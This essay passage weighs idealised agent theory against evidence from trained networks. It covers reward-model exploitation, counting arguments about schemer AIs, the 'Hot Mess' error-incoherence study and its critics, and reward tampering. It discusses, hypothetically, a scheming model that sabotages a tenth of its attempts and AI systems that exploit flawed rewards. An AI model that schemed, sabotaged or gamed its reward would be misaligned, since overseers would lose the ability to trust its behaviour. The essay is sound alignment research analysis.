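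Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would depend on whether people use the ideal to forecast the errors of real systems, to set a standard for judging those systems, or to clarify a concept. Shannon's perfect chess player is little help in forecasting which blunders a beginner will make. But it provides a standard for judging the beginner's moves and a way to define "blunder" precisely, for example as a move that turns a won position into a drawn or lost one.

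### Safety plans that rely on a second system

Ignoring a failure can be dangerous when a safety plan depends on it not happening. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (Gleave et al., 2023) points out that many plans for aligning an AI system use a second system, a helper, to train or check it. One common helper is a reward model, a network that learns to score answers as people would. The main system then learns to give answers that score highly, so its training is also a search for answers that the reward model mistakenly scores too highly.

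Suppose the helper wrongly gives top marks to one answer in 10,000. A check of 100 random answers would miss the problem 99% of the time. But if the main system tries 50,000 random answers, it has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one such answer, which training will then reinforce.

Gleave and colleagues thought this risk was high for reward models and for methods that use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems. They thought it was lower for imitation, where the main system is rewarded for matching examples and gains little by fooling a helper. They gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before AI became powerful enough to transform society, 45% that they would do so afterwards, and 35% that they never would. By "solved" they meant only that nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. These were subjective estimates from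 March 2023, but the mechanism doesn't depend on them.

If robustness remains unsolved, even very advanced systems might repeatedly exploit one another, deter one another with threats, or agree not to attack. Forecasters who treat them as ideal agents would miss these possibilities. The criticism therefore applies to using ideals for forecasting, including predicting how well a safety plan will work. A perfect helper can still serve as a standard, because if a plan would fail even with one, researchers can reject it without building anything.

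### Counting possible goals

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticised a different kind of abstract argument in their 2024 essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Some researchers worry that training will produce a schemer, an AI system that behaves well during training so that it can pursue its own goals later. One argument for this is that a great many goals would give a system a reason to behave well in training, but its developers would want only a few of them. If training picks a goal more or less at random, it will probably pick one they don't want.

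Belrose and Pope reply that similar reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. The great majority of functions that fit a training set give wrong answers on new inputs. In the example of a function on the numbers 0 to 18, the value at 0 is wrong for 18 out of 19 functions that fit the three observations. But real networks often generalise well, so we can infer little about training by counting the possibilities unless we know its inductive bias.

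This is a strong objection to giving every function equal weight, but Solomonoff induction doesn't do that. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, replied that one should count programs or parameter settings instead of functions. Simple functions then get more weight because more settings produce them, as Valle Pérez and colleagues found in a small network. This way of counting correctly predicts that networks can generalise. But it doesn't show that schemers are likely, because nobody knows how much of the parameter space produces them.

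A simplicity prior also gives some wrong forecasts. It would have suggested that the transformer trained on orbits would learn a compact law of motion, but the evidence indicates that the model relied on local rules. Belrose and Pope's criticism is therefore strongest against forecasts that assume a prior without checking whether trained networks have it.

### Whether capable systems fail at random

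Many arguments about AI risk start from an agent that consistently pursues one goal. In 2023 the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein suggested that intelligent systems might instead be a "hot mess", and that more intelligent entities generally behave less coherently. He had five people rank 60 AI models, animals, humans and organisations by intelligence, and six others rank them by how well their behaviour fits a single goal. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. This is weak evidence, since only 11 people did the ranking and they may know more about people's conflicting motives than about those of worms.

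Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is how much individual answers differ from that average. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time.

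The table shows one version of this measure for a question with four options. Each answer counts as 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and the error is the sum of the squared differences from the right answer. The study's main results for multiple-choice questions use a version based on log loss, but Hägele and colleagues report similar patterns with both versions.

| Behaviour | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
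|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong option | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| A random option each time | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| Right half the time, otherwise the same wrong option | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Right nine times in ten, otherwise the same wrong option | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The last row shows that a model can make only one kind of mistake and still score as highly incoherent. The measure used for programming tasks helps show why. If a model's code passes a test in a fraction $p$ of attempts, the error is $1-p$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$, so the error-incoherence is $p$. Over many tests, the measure is roughly the chance that the model would pass a test on another attempt after just failing it.

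### What the study found

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all current in the summer of 2025. The tasks included difficult science questions from the GPQA benchmark, 500 software repairs from SWE-bench, and safety questions, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. The researchers chose one example for its high variance, in which Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt.

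Models made less consistent errors on questions where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to require more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but errors were much less consistent in the longer half.

Model size had a less regular effect. The researchers tested Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on 5,700 general-knowledge questions. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy.

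With o4-mini on GPQA, averaging several answers reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers, up to 32, as the mathematics predicts. If variance makes up half the error for a single answer, averaging 32 answers reduces error-incoherence from 50% to about 3%. An agent acting in the real world usually can't do this, because it can't take the same irreversible action 32 times and average the results.

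In a more artificial experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained transformers with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl. They ran each model for 2,048 steps from 4,096 starting points. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers take this as a sign that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably.

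This experiment is hard to interpret because its measure can classify a completely regular mistake as variance. The models always chose their most likely output, so the variance was between starting points rather than between repeated attempts. If a model always stopped one unit short of the lowest point, whichever direction it came from, its final positions could average out to the right place, and the measure would count its error as variance.

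### Objections to the incoherence study

RobertM argues in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026) that this technical measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. He imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all its error is variance, but that is no reason to think it couldn't pursue a harmful goal. A scheming model that sabotaged a random tenth of its attempts would produce results like those in the last row of the table, even if every act of sabotage was part of a plan.

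RobertM also thinks the paper emphasised the results that best fitted its theory. In the Gemma 3 family, larger models made more consistent errors in four of the five groups of questions, and slightly less consistent errors in the hardest group. He objects to the bowl experiment because small models miss the lowest point through lack of ability rather than a wrong goal.

The researchers had also argued on theoretical grounds that we should expect incoherence, because almost none of the possible dynamical systems act as optimisers of a fixed objective. RobertM replies, using an answer he got from Claude Opus 4.5, that almost none of them produce grammatical English either. Training doesn't pick a system at random, so the rarity of optimisers is little evidence about whether training will produce one. Belrose and Pope had made much the same point against counting arguments for scheming.

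In a reply, the research team accepted some of the criticisms. They said that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had measured. In a later version of their summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

The finding about long reasoning is more robust, but its cause is uncertain. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the questions may be the cause. If a question seems to have one plausible answer after brief reasoning but several after longer reasoning, any reasoner would give more varied answers after thinking for longer. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

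The study also has little bearing on most failures of image classifiers and game-playing programs, because those failures are consistent. A fixed classifier gives an adversarial image the same wrong label every time, and the CoinRun agent kept running to the right. Invented birthdays do vary, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates. But if an ideal learner assigned equal probability to 365 dates and its answers were sampled from those probabilities, its error-incoherence would be 50% by the measure in the table. A high score therefore doesn't show that a system is far from the ideal.

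Hägele and colleagues conclude that reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in its reward, deserves relatively more attention. They divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what the developers intended. They worry that the second kind will dominate as models become more capable if the objective is badly specified. This worry is very similar to one from idealised agent theory. The study is some evidence against the forecast that a system will consistently pursue a goal nobody trained it to pursue, but it supports the older worry about rewarding the wrong thing.

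### The missing bridge to real systems

Agent foundations studies what agents are and how they can reason and pursue goals reliably. Alex_Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, writes that it's hard to see how experiments would be relevant to his work, because the powerful agents he wants to understand don't exist yet. He compares this work to the theory of computation, which people could develop without experiments once they had the idea of a computing machine.

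An anonymous commenter replied that people and current AI models already behave like agents in some ways. If a theory of agency doesn't help explain either, the commenter sees little reason to trust it about the first powerful AI systems, which may also be messy. Mathematical elegance isn't enough reason to trust a theory, because people remember the elegant theories that proved useful and forget the rest. Computation may also be unusually easy to formalise.

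Another commenter, aysja, defended reasoning from first principles with examples such as Turing machines, information theory and Einstein's thought experiments about relativity. Most experiments lead nowhere too, and a few great theoretical successes may justify many failures. The anonymous commenter answered that the successful theories survived because scientists tested and corrected them.

I find the anonymous commenter's last point persuasive for claims about real systems, though a theorem about an ideal learner doesn't need an experiment to be true.

 

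Some work does connect idealised frameworks to trained networks. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks that matched an exact Bayesian mixture on one family of problems, and Li and Teng derived limits on how badly a near-ideal predictor can fail. But neither result can be used to predict a particular mistake by a particular network. In the research agenda *Learning Theory*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asks for guarantees about agents that can run on real hardware, rather than about Solomonoff induction.

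AISI also notes that most explanations of failures outside the training distribution are given only after the failures occur. Researchers say that a model relied on a brittle shortcut, but they rarely have a theory that could have predicted which one. Idealised theory is therefore not the only approach that predicts errors poorly.

The lack of a link between idealised models and trained networks is mainly a problem for forecasting. It also matters for clarifying concepts, because a precise definition of agency has little practical use if nobody can tell whether it applies to a real system. It matters less for setting a standard to judge networks against. Richardson and Weiss needed only the best possible classifier for their images to measure how far each network fell short.

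### Problems that remain with unlimited computation

Eliezer Yudkowsky defends the study of ideals in his writing on "unbounded analysis". He argues that if we can't say how to solve a problem even with unlimited computing power, we don't yet understand what the solution has to do. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a system meant to fill its environment with as much diamond as possible, where diamond is defined as a particular arrangement of atoms. An ideal learner's hypotheses are programs that predict observations, and nothing in those programs has to be labelled "carbon atom".

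It might be possible to find the atoms in a program that simulates atomic physics. Finding them would be harder if the best program simulated quantum physics, which describes the world in different terms. A faster computer wouldn't help, because nobody has specified what it should look for. Soares and Fallenstein call this the ontology identification problem.

This is a good way to separate a lack of understanding from a lack of computation. It also applies to photographs. An ideal learner that has seen only ordinary labelled photographs might still be fooled by altered ones, so part of the task is to specify which alterations shouldn't matter.

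Idealised frameworks are of little help when unlimited computation would remove the problem. Exhaustive search would solve Go, but KataGo can't search that far, so it still loses to cyclic attacks. To understand this failure, researchers had to study what a limited program learned from its own games.

Soares and Fallenstein accept that practical applications have often come before theory. They argue that theory should come first when mistakes can kill people, because good test results don't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. In one of their examples, an evolutionary algorithm had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. Its design instead used tracks on a circuit board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers.

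The example supports their warning about unexpected solutions. It is also a warning to theorists that an idealised model can omit the part of the world that a real system exploits. A simulation that included only the features that seemed relevant would have left out the radio signals.

### Measuring the distance from the ideal

Ebtekar and colleagues treat Solomonoff induction as the best possible form of inference with unlimited computation, not as a practical algorithm. On this view, researchers can measure and explain how far a network departs from the ideal. Richardson and Weiss, for example, needed the optimal classifier for comparison to know that much more robustness was possible on their images than the networks achieved.

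An ideal is difficult to use as a standard because researchers can rarely calculate it for real photographs or human text, and because it may measure the wrong thing. The most accurate classifier on ordinary images can be fragile, so a network that moves closer to it may become easier to attack. Li and Teng also show that a model can be close to the ideal on average and still make terrible predictions in rare environments, so anyone concerned about rare disasters needs a standard that counts them.

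Idealised models would also become more useful for forecasting if capable systems became more like them. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that successful AI methods have come to rely on less built-in structure and support more general kinds of computation. Image recognition, for example, moved from hand-designed features to convolutional networks, and then largely to designs with even fewer built-in assumptions about images.

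Li and Teng's formula gives a rough idea of how much this might help with rare failures. In an environment that supplies about a billionth of the training data, reducing a predictor's gap from a thousandth of a bit to a millionth would lower the limit on its total error from about 735,000 to about 970, which is still far above the exact mixture's limit of 21.

A similar argument applies to goals. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a small fee for each swap it prefers. Someone can keep offering it the same three swaps until it runs out of money. Competition or training might therefore remove inconsistent preferences, but only those that harm the agent in the situations it meets. KataGo's misjudgement of rings did it very little harm in self-play, so self-play didn't correct it.

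Capable systems may therefore come to resemble the ideal in common situations while remaining very different in rare ones. A forecast based on the ideal would be least reliable in those rare situations, which are the ones an attacker is most likely to look for.

### Studying the gaps themselves

In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant study how real agents differ from ideal ones. Unlike AIXI, a real agent is part of the world it acts in, which creates several problems.

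Such an agent is smaller than the world, so it can't hold a complete model of it, and the true process may not be among its hypotheses. It may also have to reason about its own decisions and design successors that are more capable than it is but still share its goals. It is made of parts, and a part that searches for solutions might work towards a different goal from the whole.

Demski and Garrabrant use the idealised model to clarify concepts and treat the places where it breaks down as open problems, so agent foundations does not simply ignore the limits of real agents. But solving those problems would not necessarily explain the mistakes of neural networks. Overlapping features in an image classifier and unfamiliar positional encodings in a transformer result from particular designs and training methods. A general theory of embedded agents might explain why any limited system must make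 some mistakes without identifying these particular ones.

### Combining thought experiments with evidence

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, proposed a middle position in his 2022 blog series *More Is Different for AI*. He contrasts an engineering approach, which starts from experiments on current systems, with a philosophical approach, which starts from thought experiments about very advanced ones. He thinks many machine learning researchers underrate the philosophical approach, because larger systems can develop abilities and problems that smaller ones lack. But he argues that experimental findings generalise surprisingly far.

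Steinhardt recommends using several reference points, or "anchors", to predict what future systems will be like. These include current AI systems, humans, and thought experiments about an ideal optimiser. The thought experiments can suggest failures that haven't happened yet, but they leave out much of what determines how a network behaves, including its inductive bias.

Research on reward shows how theory and experiment can correct each other. Thought experiments about ideal agents gave researchers a reason to look for reward tampering before any system was capable of it. Experiments such as CoinRun then showed that a trained agent may pursue something other than its reward. Theory can suggest what to test next, such as whether a model will tamper with its reward in a way that training has never reinforced, but finding out requires experiments on trained models.
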